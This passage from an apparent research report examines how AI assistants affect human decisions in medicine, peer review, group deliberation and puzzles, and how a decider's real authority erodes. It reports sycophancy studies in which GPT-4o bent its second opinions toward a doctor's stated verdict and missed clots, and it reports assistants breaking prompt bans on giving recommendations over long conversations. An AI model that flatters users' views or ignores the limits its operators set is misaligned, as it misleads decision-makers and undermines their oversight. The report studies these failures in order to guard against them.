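Suppose a certain finding appears in 60% of patients who go on to need a ventilator and 20% of those who don't. Its weight is ln(60/20), or about +1.1. A finding that appears in 20% of the first group and 40% of the second has a weight of ln(20/40), or about −0.7. Software can show these weights separately and leave the person to judge them. If it adds them up, the total is close to a verdict. In Le and colleagues' experiments, people decided more accurately with evidence of this kind than with a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, and slightly more often relied on it too little.

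Evaluative AI is gentler than a critic because it offers support as well as objections. But Miller also cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists whose results support challenging an early view. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. When a model acts as critic, the person reaches the initial conclusion and the model helps look for evidence against it.

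Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the person has time to explore. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Reading evidence also takes more effort than accepting an answer.

### An assistant that recommends and one that comments

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), Reicherts and colleagues compared the two kinds of help on an investment task. They asked 21 people, 18 of them experienced with exchange-traded funds, to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old from a list of 31 funds. Participants first invested $10,000 without help. They then revised the portfolio twice in an invented future, with another $10,000 and a different assistant each time, in random order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

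The recommending assistant named funds to buy or sell when the person pressed a button. The commenting assistant required the person to write a plan with reasons first, then returned that text with its feedback inserted in bold. Its prompt included an instruction not to recommend specific funds, but it occasionally did so in a trial run.

| | Recommending assistant | Commenting assistant |
|---|---|---|
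| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Fall in unevenness across countries | 0.369 | 0.732 |
| Fall in unevenness across sectors | 0.349 | 0.275 |
| Time on the revision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined, of 31 | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Mental workload score | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Trades showing the assistant's influence | 45% (it had suggested them) | 23% (not in the written plan) |
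| Participants who got new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Participants who found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing it | 43% | 67% |
| Participants who preferred it | 11 | 10 |

Reicherts and colleagues conclude that commentary led to slightly better outcomes. This is true of the spread across countries, but the recommending assistant did slightly better on the spread across sectors. The number of countries added also varied far more among participants than between the assistants, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 5.9 against a difference of 0.67. The researchers ran no significance tests, and with 21 participants, few of these differences would be likely to pass one.

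With recommendations, 18 people were confident in their decisions, but only nine were satisfied once they saw the result. With commentary, 14 were confident and 14 were satisfied. Perhaps people who had worked through their own reasons understood the risks better. But writing the plans, which took participants over eight minutes, could explain the difference by itself. The experiment can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of commentary because everyone who wrote a plan also got comments on it.

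Preferences were evenly split. Some participants felt that recommendations took the thinking away from them, while others found the comments too general to act on. People who were still forming a plan got the most from the comments, while those with a finished plan tended to defend it. A critic therefore needs a real draft to work on, but should comment before the person grows attached to the draft. The doctor could ask for criticism after three sentences of reasoning, before she tells the family or phones the other hospital.

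Several participants took the comments mainly as reassurance. One admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed the strategy, and another saw that such confirmation could cause overconfidence. Some found the assistant too positive, a tendency the researchers attribute to GPT-4o.

### Sycophancy in a second opinion

That positive tone is a mild form of sycophancy. One likely cause is training on answers scored by people, who tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is especially damaging in a critic, whose job is to disagree when there is reason to.

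Chappidi and colleagues measured something close to it with 100 radiology reports from patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Half of the patients had a clot. The researchers left out any report containing the letters "embol", which removed the easy cases. They then asked GPT-4o twice for a second opinion on each report, saying once that a doctor had judged the case negative and once that the doctor had judged it positive. In a separate run, they asked for a prediction without giving a doctor's view.

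| What the prompt stated | Clots found, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | Agreement with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor's view | 44 | 1 | – |
| Doctor judged it negative | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Doctor judged it positive | 45 | 1 | 46% |

The counts follow from the published rates. When the model was told that the doctor's judgement was "negative", its sensitivity (the share of real clots it found) was 0.80, so it missed ten clots. It agreed with the doctor on those ten and on all 50 clear cases, or 60 cases out of 100. When told "positive", it had a sensitivity of 0.90 and agreed on 45 clots and one false alarm, or 46 cases. The paper's table of agreement rates reverses these two figures, probably because its rows were swapped, since the paper's text also describes more agreement with the negative judgement.

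Six answers changed with the doctor's stated view, and all six moved towards it. That is a small number, but five of the six patients had a clot. A second opinion is most valuable when the doctor has missed something, and in that situation the model found 40 clots, compared with 44 when it had no doctor's view to follow. (The difference between 40 and 44 could be due to chance. The difference between the two doctor prompts probably isn't, with a p-value of 0.03.)

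The source of the judgement may matter too. When the prompt attributed the judgement to an AI model and asked whether it was accurate, GPT-4o agreed 49% of the time for both positive and negative judgements. The wording of the task also differed, so deference to doctors is only one possible explanation.

Evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from the coder's role. A user's stated belief swayed the results of Miao's agents but not the estimates of Alizadeh's agents, perhaps because Miao's agents had more options to choose from. A critic also has many options, because it chooses which faults to raise and how hard to press them.

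### Devil's advocates in groups

Committees have long asked one member to argue against the favoured option, but that member often does it half-heartedly or worries about what colleagues will think. Several researchers have used an AI model for this instead, because it has no standing in the group to lose.

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 350 people in 120 small groups. Members predicted individually whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, saw a deliberately flawed AI program's prediction, discussed the case and then decided. In some groups, a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, argued against either the group's majority or the program's prediction. It either posted three points at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

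Of the four designs, only the advocate that replied throughout and argued against the program made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or about seven percentage points on a case that 60% of groups would otherwise get right. The result was only just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.047), and if none of the four designs worked, the chance that at least one would pass by luck is up to about 19%. Arguing against the majority, which is closest to the critic's role, had no significant effect, but the interactive version of that design had only 17 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

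Members of the most accurate groups also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A hospital that judged its critic by a satisfaction survey might therefore switch off an effective one.

A later experiment showed a larger effect, but it didn't test criticism separately from other kinds of help. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring task in which each member had some private information about the candidates. GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wasn't told which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with this help and 32.6% of groups without it.

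Groups received all three kinds of help at once, so the results don't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Because success required a unanimous vote, part of the gain may have come from groups that would otherwise have split. When the model addressed the whole group, members revealed more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7). This is more encouraging because the improvement came from information the members already had.

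*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 paper on groups with unequal power, suggests that moderate challenge from an AI improves decisions, but too much overloads people and makes them stop using the tool. This is a hypothesis drawn from interviews. One junior participant welcomed no longer being the only dissenter, while another thought the AI wasn't worth the energy if the outcome was going to be the same.

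### Two trials in peer review

Scientific conferences offer evidence from real decisions. Reviewers read a paper, write comments and give scores, and senior researchers decide whether to accept it.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, that randomly selected about half of roughly 45,000 reviews for feedback. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the paper and the finished review, but was not given the reviewer's scores. About an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, the system sent them private comments on vague criticisms, apparent misreadings and rude remarks. This timing almost exactly matched the critic's role. A separate step removed trivial comments before they were sent, and reviewers could ignore the rest.

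Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised one in 89, although those pairs came from reviewers who had taken up most of their feedback. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

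The system's role did not include raising new objections to a paper, so a big change in decisions would have been surprising. The trial shows that people will improve their stated reasons when a model criticises those reasons after they are written. It gives little evidence that better-stated reasons lead to different decisions.

The AAAI-26 conference used a much more forceful critic. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-stage system that wrote one clearly labelled review, with no scores or recommendations, for each of 22,977 papers. These reviews criticised the papers, not the human reviewers' drafts, and each paper also received at least two human reviews. In a voluntary survey, respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews for finding technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to +2, but thought them more likely to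 overemphasise minor issues. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

Among reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% reported that it changed their evaluation of the paper. Most evaluations may already have been sound, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the critic failed. To find out, someone would have to check whether the changed evaluations were better than the originals.

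### Criticism that is too weak or too one-sided

A critic can be useless because its objections never change a bad plan. It can also do harm, because its objections talk people out of good ones. Both effects fit into one formula. Suppose there are two options, one of them right, and the person's drafts are right with probability a. After reading the criticism, the person abandons a share r of the right drafts and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The final decisions are then right with probability

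A = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c.

A critic can lower the accuracy of a doctor whose plans are right 80% of the time. If it leads her to correct 60% of her wrong plans but also to drop 30% of her right ones, her accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 68%. If she drops only 5% of the right ones, her accuracy rises to 88%. She benefits only if the share of wrong plans she corrects is more than four times the share of right plans she drops. For a doctor who is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, so a critic has to be more selective when the doctor is more accurate.

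A model that always criticises the draft decision isn't selective, because it can find something to say against any plan. Chappidi and colleagues saw this when they asked GPT-4o to explain opposite conclusions about the same report. It described a small filling defect in a lung artery as a sign of a clot in one answer, and as possibly falling short of the threshold for a diagnosis in the other. Both readings sound competent. A doctor who saw only the one that contradicted her couldn't tell that the model could argue her side just as fluently, and when there are only two options, such one-sided criticism amounts to a recommendation.

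### Controls for the critic's role

The most direct protection against sycophancy is to hide the person's verdict from the model. Thakkar's system withheld the scores, though the text of a review usually reveals the reviewer's opinion. The doctor can go further by writing two short plans with reasons, one for transferring the patient and one for keeping her and reassessing in two hours. The software records which plan the doctor favours and sends both to the model unlabelled. The favoured plan will probably be better written, so the model may still guess which it is, but it is no longer given a doctor's judgement to defer to.

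The model should then give the strongest case against each plan. If there are only two plans, the strongest case against one is also the strongest case for the other. Criticising every plan also protects against one-sided criticism, but equal treatment can make a weak option look respectable. The hospital can limit this by requiring the model to link each objection to an entry in the record or a study in the evidence file, and to specify what finding would settle it. A doctor can act on "The 2 a.m. reading may be wrong; repeat it with a new sensor," but not on "Consider the risks of transfer."

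Three objections per plan is a sensible maximum, because reviewers in the ICLR trial who received fewer comments tended to act on more of them. The model must also be allowed to return none, since a critic that must always give three objections will resort to trivia. Thakkar's system gave no feedback on 2,692 reviews because they needed none. Like the summariser, the critic must not give verdicts, scores or rankings.

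Before using the critic, the hospital should test it on old cases. One test is to run each case twice, attributing opposite verdicts to the doctor, as in the radiology experiment, and count how often the objections change. Another is to plant errors, as Biswas and colleagues did in published papers. Their system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance, which matches the complaints about its judgement.

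That benchmark measures only what the critic finds. The hospital also needs to know what doctors do with the criticism, so it should give them a mix of faulty and sound plans and record the share of faulty plans they change (c in the formula) and the share of sound ones (r). If doctors change too many sound plans, the hospital should tighten the requirements for an objection or drop the critic.

The doctor answers each objection in one line, either changing the plan or giving her reason for keeping it. This takes a minute or two and makes the objections harder to skim past. It also shows when the model lacks the information to help further. For example, the model can point out that the plan omits the patient's wish to stay near her family, but it can't learn how strongly the patient feels about this, so the doctor has to ask.

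## Why people defer while still signing

After answering the critic's objections, the doctor signs the transfer order. Her signature records who had the right to decide, but not whether she had her own view or accepted the one on the screen. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate it. Those executives, in turn, often approve their divisions' projects without examining them.

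### How often the assistant decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss can choose one of several projects or none, and a subordinate investigates them and proposes one. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns it with probability e. An informed boss picks her own favourite. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate in effect decides in

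(1 − E) × e

of cases. The same formula works for a decider and an AI assistant. If the decider forms an independent view in 20% of cases and the assistant has a usable proposal in 95%, the assistant decides in 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of them, and the decider signs them all. An assistant limited to the four roles shouldn't make proposals, but a summary or risk figure that points one way can serve as one.

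In the model, it is rational for the boss to approve the proposal. Picking a project blindly would risk disaster, while the subordinate's favourite gives her, on average, a fraction α of what her own favourite would. (α is higher when their interests are closer.) This assumes that the proposal is never worse than doing nothing. A transfer can be worse than nothing, so the doctor needs a stricter rule. If a right proposal gains G compared with what she would have done unaided, and a wrong one loses L, following it is worthwhile only if the probability that it is right is above L/(G + L). When a wrong transfer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 80%. On some tasks an AI model alone does better than a person who can overrule it, and a low E may then be better.

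The boss also chooses how hard to check. If her favourite project is worth B, her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of checking.

More checking gains her (1 − αe)B per unit of E, and this gain shrinks as the assistant gets better. Suppose the effort of checking subtracts B × E²/2 from her gain. Her best E is then 1 − αe. With a mediocre assistant (α = 0.8, e = 0.5), she forms her own view in 60% of cases and the assistant decides 20%. With a good one (α = 0.9, e = 0.95), she forms her own view in about 15% and the assistant decides 81%. Her results improve on average and the role description hasn't changed, but she makes far fewer of the decisions herself.

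Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI assistants badly in some respects. In the model, an uninformed subordinate admits ignorance, but an AI assistant often answers anyway, so receiving a proposal is weaker evidence that the proposal is good. The boss in the model also always knows whether she is informed, and she can investigate without the proposal influencing what she finds, which is hard for a doctor who has already read the assistant's page. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for a boss to hold back is that human subordinates work harder when she overrules them less, and software doesn't need that encouragement.

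### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the rest.

Their three preregistered experiments covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI access could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

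| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

Compared with working without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 points higher when the assistant was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time.

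The 80% probably overstates the assistant's influence. More than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, so some people who "followed" the assistant would have chosen the same tempting answer without it. The drop in accuracy is a better measure because it compares randomly assigned groups. Since people opened the chat on only about half of the puzzles, the drop on those puzzles was probably nearer 27 points.

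People with AI access were also more confident. In the first experiment they rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. The gap was smaller in the third experiment, at 82% against 78%. The second had no group without AI access. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw suggests one reason is that AI sounds confident and shows few signs of doubt.

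In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they had become more discriminating, not just more suspicious. But they still solved only 46% of puzzles when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% without AI. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback had the larger effect, because everyone in that group got both.

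Shaw and Nave stress that surrender is not inherently irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their results support this. In the first experiment, the assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those without it. Assuming people used it in the same way, an assistant that was right more than about 36% of the time would have raised average accuracy on these puzzles. But average accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of mistake does far more harm than another.

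### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Someone solving a puzzle has to give an answer, but a doctor can often wait, repeat a test or phone the intensive care unit. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI makes people less likely to withhold judgement. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong.

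In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. Across the conditions without payment, people with AI answered 9% of questions correctly and people without it 28%, so consulting the AI must have led some of them to give up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

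In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second of these, people were reminded of the payment before every question. Those with AI asked for its advice 4.5 times out of six, down from 5.3, and declined 8% of questions, up from 2%. People without AI who faced the same payments declined 41%. Showing the advice automatically made little difference.

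Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the results can't reflect the benefits of relying on a good tool. They show that having an answer available can stop people from saying "I don't know", even when answering makes them worse off. The participants weren't necessarily foolish, since nobody told them that the advice was bad, and a person who expects an AI to be right more than half the time has good reason to answer under those payments. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same extent when the AI is usually right. The design also can't show how often real assistants mislead people. Some newer models often answered the same questions correctly, although all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest one.

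The confidence result matters most for the formula because the formula assumes that deciders know when they have no view of their own. If reading an answer raises a person's confidence from 30 to 76, she may consider herself informed and see no reason to wait.

### Professionals

Doctors know more about medicine than most people know about films, and they have more at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

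Blinded reviewers gave physicians with unaltered advice an average score of 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, physicians given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those cases. The physicians could use other diagnostic resources and didn't have to open the recommendations. But every physician had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. It also tested recommendations, the stage at which wrong advice tends to do the most harm.

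Experienced professionals defer less to wrong AI suggestions, but they still defer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, and few hospitals would keep a real one with that error rate.

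A decider is also less likely to catch an error when the output is hard to check. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), reports that people defer more when an output is harder for them to verify independently, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help. A doctor can check a potassium reading in seconds, but she would have to read twelve years of notes to check a claim that nothing in them rules out a transfer.

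Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

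This is an easy way to direct a busy doctor's attention. But it may work better on planted errors than on natural ones, because the three rating models had no reason to make the planted mistakes. They may make the same natural errors as the assistant, and the light would then be green when the doctor most needs a warning.

### Does the skill to disagree fade?

Forming an independent view takes skill, and a person who rarely does it may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which software can highlight possible growths. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors started using AI in other examinations. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain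 part of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
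| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends to a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the drop in the 2025 study. Of the seven inexperienced doctors, three did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

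The evidence on skill loss is therefore mixed, and it concerns spotting shapes on a screen. Weighing a patient's wishes against the risk of a journey is a different skill that might fade faster, more slowly or not at all. A hospital can find out by having doctors handle some practice cases without the assistant and tracking their results from year to year.

### Advice by default, on request or as questions

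Designers can choose how easily advice reaches the person making a decision. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to policy, tested this with 3,793 British and American adults in four groups, as reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The first group had no AI. The second could click to chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The third received the model's advice before answering. According to the report's summary, this advice was shown by default, but according to its methods section, people had to send the model a message first. The fourth group also had to send a message, but the model was instructed to ask reflective questions and not give answers.

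Each scenario tested a known bias except one, a moral dilemma about a runaway train. The figures below are the size of the effect in each group, in percentage points unless marked otherwise. A smaller number means less bias.

| Scenario and measure | No AI | On request | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy: fewer people choose a cheap subscription once an inferior expensive one joins the list | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
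| Sunk cost: more people keep a worse room if they have already paid for it | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: more people abandon the better route after one unlucky trip | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring: rise in the median estimate of daily US births after seeing a high random number | 24,000 births | 10,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 20,000 |
| Moral dilemma: gap between approving of diverting the train and of pushing a man in front of it | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56 |

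Showing the advice had the largest effect on all four biases, significantly reducing three and tripling the decoy effect. In BIT's own tests of the decoy question, the model's output sometimes explained how the decoy pushes people towards the expensive option, then recommended that option as the most logical choice. When people saw advice by default, their performance rose and fell with its quality, much like that of Shaw and Nave's participants.

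Advice on request clearly helped only with anchoring, and it made the decoy effect somewhat worse. Reflective questions did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. They made people's answers to the two versions of the moral dilemma more consistent, but that is an improvement only if the two cases deserve the same answer. These results are discouraging if an assistant is meant to protect judgement just by asking questions. A critic, by contrast, has a written plan to examine and responds with specific objections.

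The group differences could be misleading, because 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those shown advice and 65% of those asked reflective questions. Those who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that some results could shrink substantially or reverse under worst-case assumptions about those who left.

At the end, BIT removed the AI and gave everyone new decoy and sunk-cost scenarios. The groups showed no significant differences, so any benefit from the AI had not lasted after it was removed. A few minutes with a chatbot is a weak test of learning, but the result doesn't support the idea that good advice trains people to manage without it.

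### Volume and time

An overloaded decision-maker checks less even if her attitude to the assistant never changes. Aghion and Tirole extend their model to a boss with several subordinates, where checking gets harder as her total effort rises. Under the illustrative assumption about effort used earlier, a doctor who would form her own view in 60% of cases when one source sends her proposals would do so in only 10% when six do.

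Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole work out when a boss should approve a proposal without checking it at all. If checking delays the decision but has no other cost, and a benefit now is worth no more than one later, the condition is

h × T ≤ α / (1 − α),

where h is the initial chance per minute that checking will settle the question and T is how many minutes the decision will stay useful. Suppose α is 0.8, so the right-hand side is 4, and h is 10% per minute. If the decision stays useful for an hour, h × T is 6 and the boss should check for a while. If it stays useful for half an hour, h × T is 3 and she should sign at once. This again assumes that a bad proposal is no worse than doing nothing, so nobody should apply the rule to a decision that could kill someone.

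Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. They didn't open the assistant's chat more often than people without a limit, and they followed its wrong answers at about the same rate (72% and 75%). But in the pooled data, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they overrode it and solved the puzzle about 18% of the time in ordinary conditions, compared with 6% under the limit.

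The volume and stakes were far greater in the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's AI-enabled system Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. A single team approving them all would have had no time to investigate any, while 20 teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each.

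One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

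The school strike can't be considered a proven case of deference to AI until the findings are public. But a human final decision shows only who had formal authority, while real authority depends on what that person had time to examine and which sources they could use. If outdated intelligence was the cause, more time with the same file might not have helped. The reviewer would have needed an independent source, such as a recent image.

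### Keeping the decider's own view

The critic's role already requires a written draft. A hospital can raise and measure E by asking the doctor for one earlier line, such as "Probably transfer; 60% sure; worried about the journey", before she sees any output that could point towards an answer. The software should hide the output until she saves that line. In Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw similarly advises people who want to protect their critical thinking to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge or refine it. His experiments with Nave didn't test that order, so the idea is sensible but has little direct evidence. "Not enough to decide" should be an acceptable entry, because otherwise people will invent a view to get past the screen.

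Like the drafts written for the critic, these entries show what the assistant changed. Suppose the doctor's first view conflicts with the assistant's output in 40 of 200 cases, and her final decision agrees with the assistant in 38 of those. The assistant may have been right, but the hospital should read some of the 38 cases to find out.

The time available per case limits E. A reviewer who has four hours and needs 12 minutes to form an independent view can form 20 of them. If she has 60 cases, E can't exceed one third, so an assistant that makes proposals in 95% of cases will decide at least 63% of all cases. A manager can calculate this before introducing the assistant, and should recalculate it whenever someone proposes using the time it saves to increase the caseload. If the caseload can't fall, the reviewer should form her 20 views on the cases where a mistake would do the most damage,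 plus a few chosen at random.

Planting errors in closed cases, as proposed for the asylum summaries, shows whether people are checking. The test needs a fair number of errors, because catching 18 out of 30 is consistent with a true detection rate of about 42% to 75%. The errors should include omissions and slanted summaries as well as factual mistakes such as wrong doses. Half of the recommendations in the physician trials were wrong, but people may be less alert when errors are rare, so the hospital should plant errors in only a small share of cases.

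Feedback on outcomes is harder to provide in a hospital than in a puzzle experiment, where participants learned the right answer immediately. The doctor may wait weeks to hear how her patient did, and she will never know what would have happened if the patient had stayed. A single result can also be misleading. In BIT's taxi scenario, one unlucky trip made people without AI 32 points more likely to switch to a route they knew was late more often. The hospital should therefore report results for many transfers together, separating cases where the doctor kept her first view from those where she changed it after seeing the assistant's output. Planted errors allow faster feedback, because the doctor can learn the same day which ones she missed.

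## How an assistant's role widens, and the case for letting it

An assistant's job can grow beyond its role description without anyone deciding that it should. A hospital that introduces a summariser in January may find by December that the summariser is picking patients for transfer. Each step saves somebody a few minutes, and the same doctor still signs off at the end.

### Verdicts in conversation

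An assistant's role widens most simply when the doctor reads the summary and types "what would you do?" Duke found with Scout that such requests for a judgement are common. Some consumer services let users choose the role. Chappidi and colleagues mention duck.ai, a chat service whose users can switch the model between jobs such as summariser, editor and brainstorm partner.

A model can also give a verdict without being asked, as Reicherts and colleagues' commenting assistant occasionally did despite its prompt. Training may encourage this, because the people who score a model's answers may well find them more helpful when they end with advice.

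Both risks grow with the length of the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Li's team suspects that the original instruction carries less weight as other text accumulates. Even without drift, the chance of at least one failure rises with each reply. If a model keeps to a ban on recommendations in 99% of its replies, the chance of at least one breach in 40 replies is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

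Forgetting may not be the main cause. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints and banned moves, and asked them to restate the brief between rounds. The models often broke constraints they could still restate. One judge put the rate above 50% for four of the seven models, and another put it above 50% for six. Restating the brief reduced these violations in only some models, so repeating the ban isn't a dependable remedy.

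Some models keep to simple rules. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), GPT-4.1 kept to its constraints for four turns despite conflicting requests about style. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit on the second and third turns, then complied again after a reminder. A word limit is an easy rule to keep because users rarely care much about breaking it, whereas a ban on recommendations withholds something they want. Models in the *RoleFUZZER* experiment broke rules of that second kind most often. A hospital should therefore test its own ban in conversations as long as those its doctors have, and start a new session for each patient.

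### Labels that become cut-offs

A role can also widen while the model's output stays the same. Suppose an assistant marks some patients "high priority" to help a ward organise its morning. Staff read those patients' files first and, on busy days, read no others. On those days the label works as a cut-off, though nobody changed the software or wrote a new rule.

Software engineering researchers often use language models to automate tasks, and rarely to advise a person who then decides. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (Gomes, Selb and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found 69 tasks that researchers had given to language models. It classed 42 as automation, with little or no human involvement, 13 as augmentation of human work and 13 as evaluation. Only one was decision support, in which the model advises and a person makes the final judgement.

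The most common jobs were assigning items to categories (17 tasks) and screening them against criteria (14). In one paper, a model scored code reviews out of ten, and the researchers kept only those above a threshold. Gomes and colleagues point out that in such tasks the model produces the decision itself. Most of these decisions were small, and a mislabelled code review does far less harm than a wrong transfer. The review also covers only published research, so its proportions may not hold in hospitals or banks.

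### The Veterans Affairs contracts

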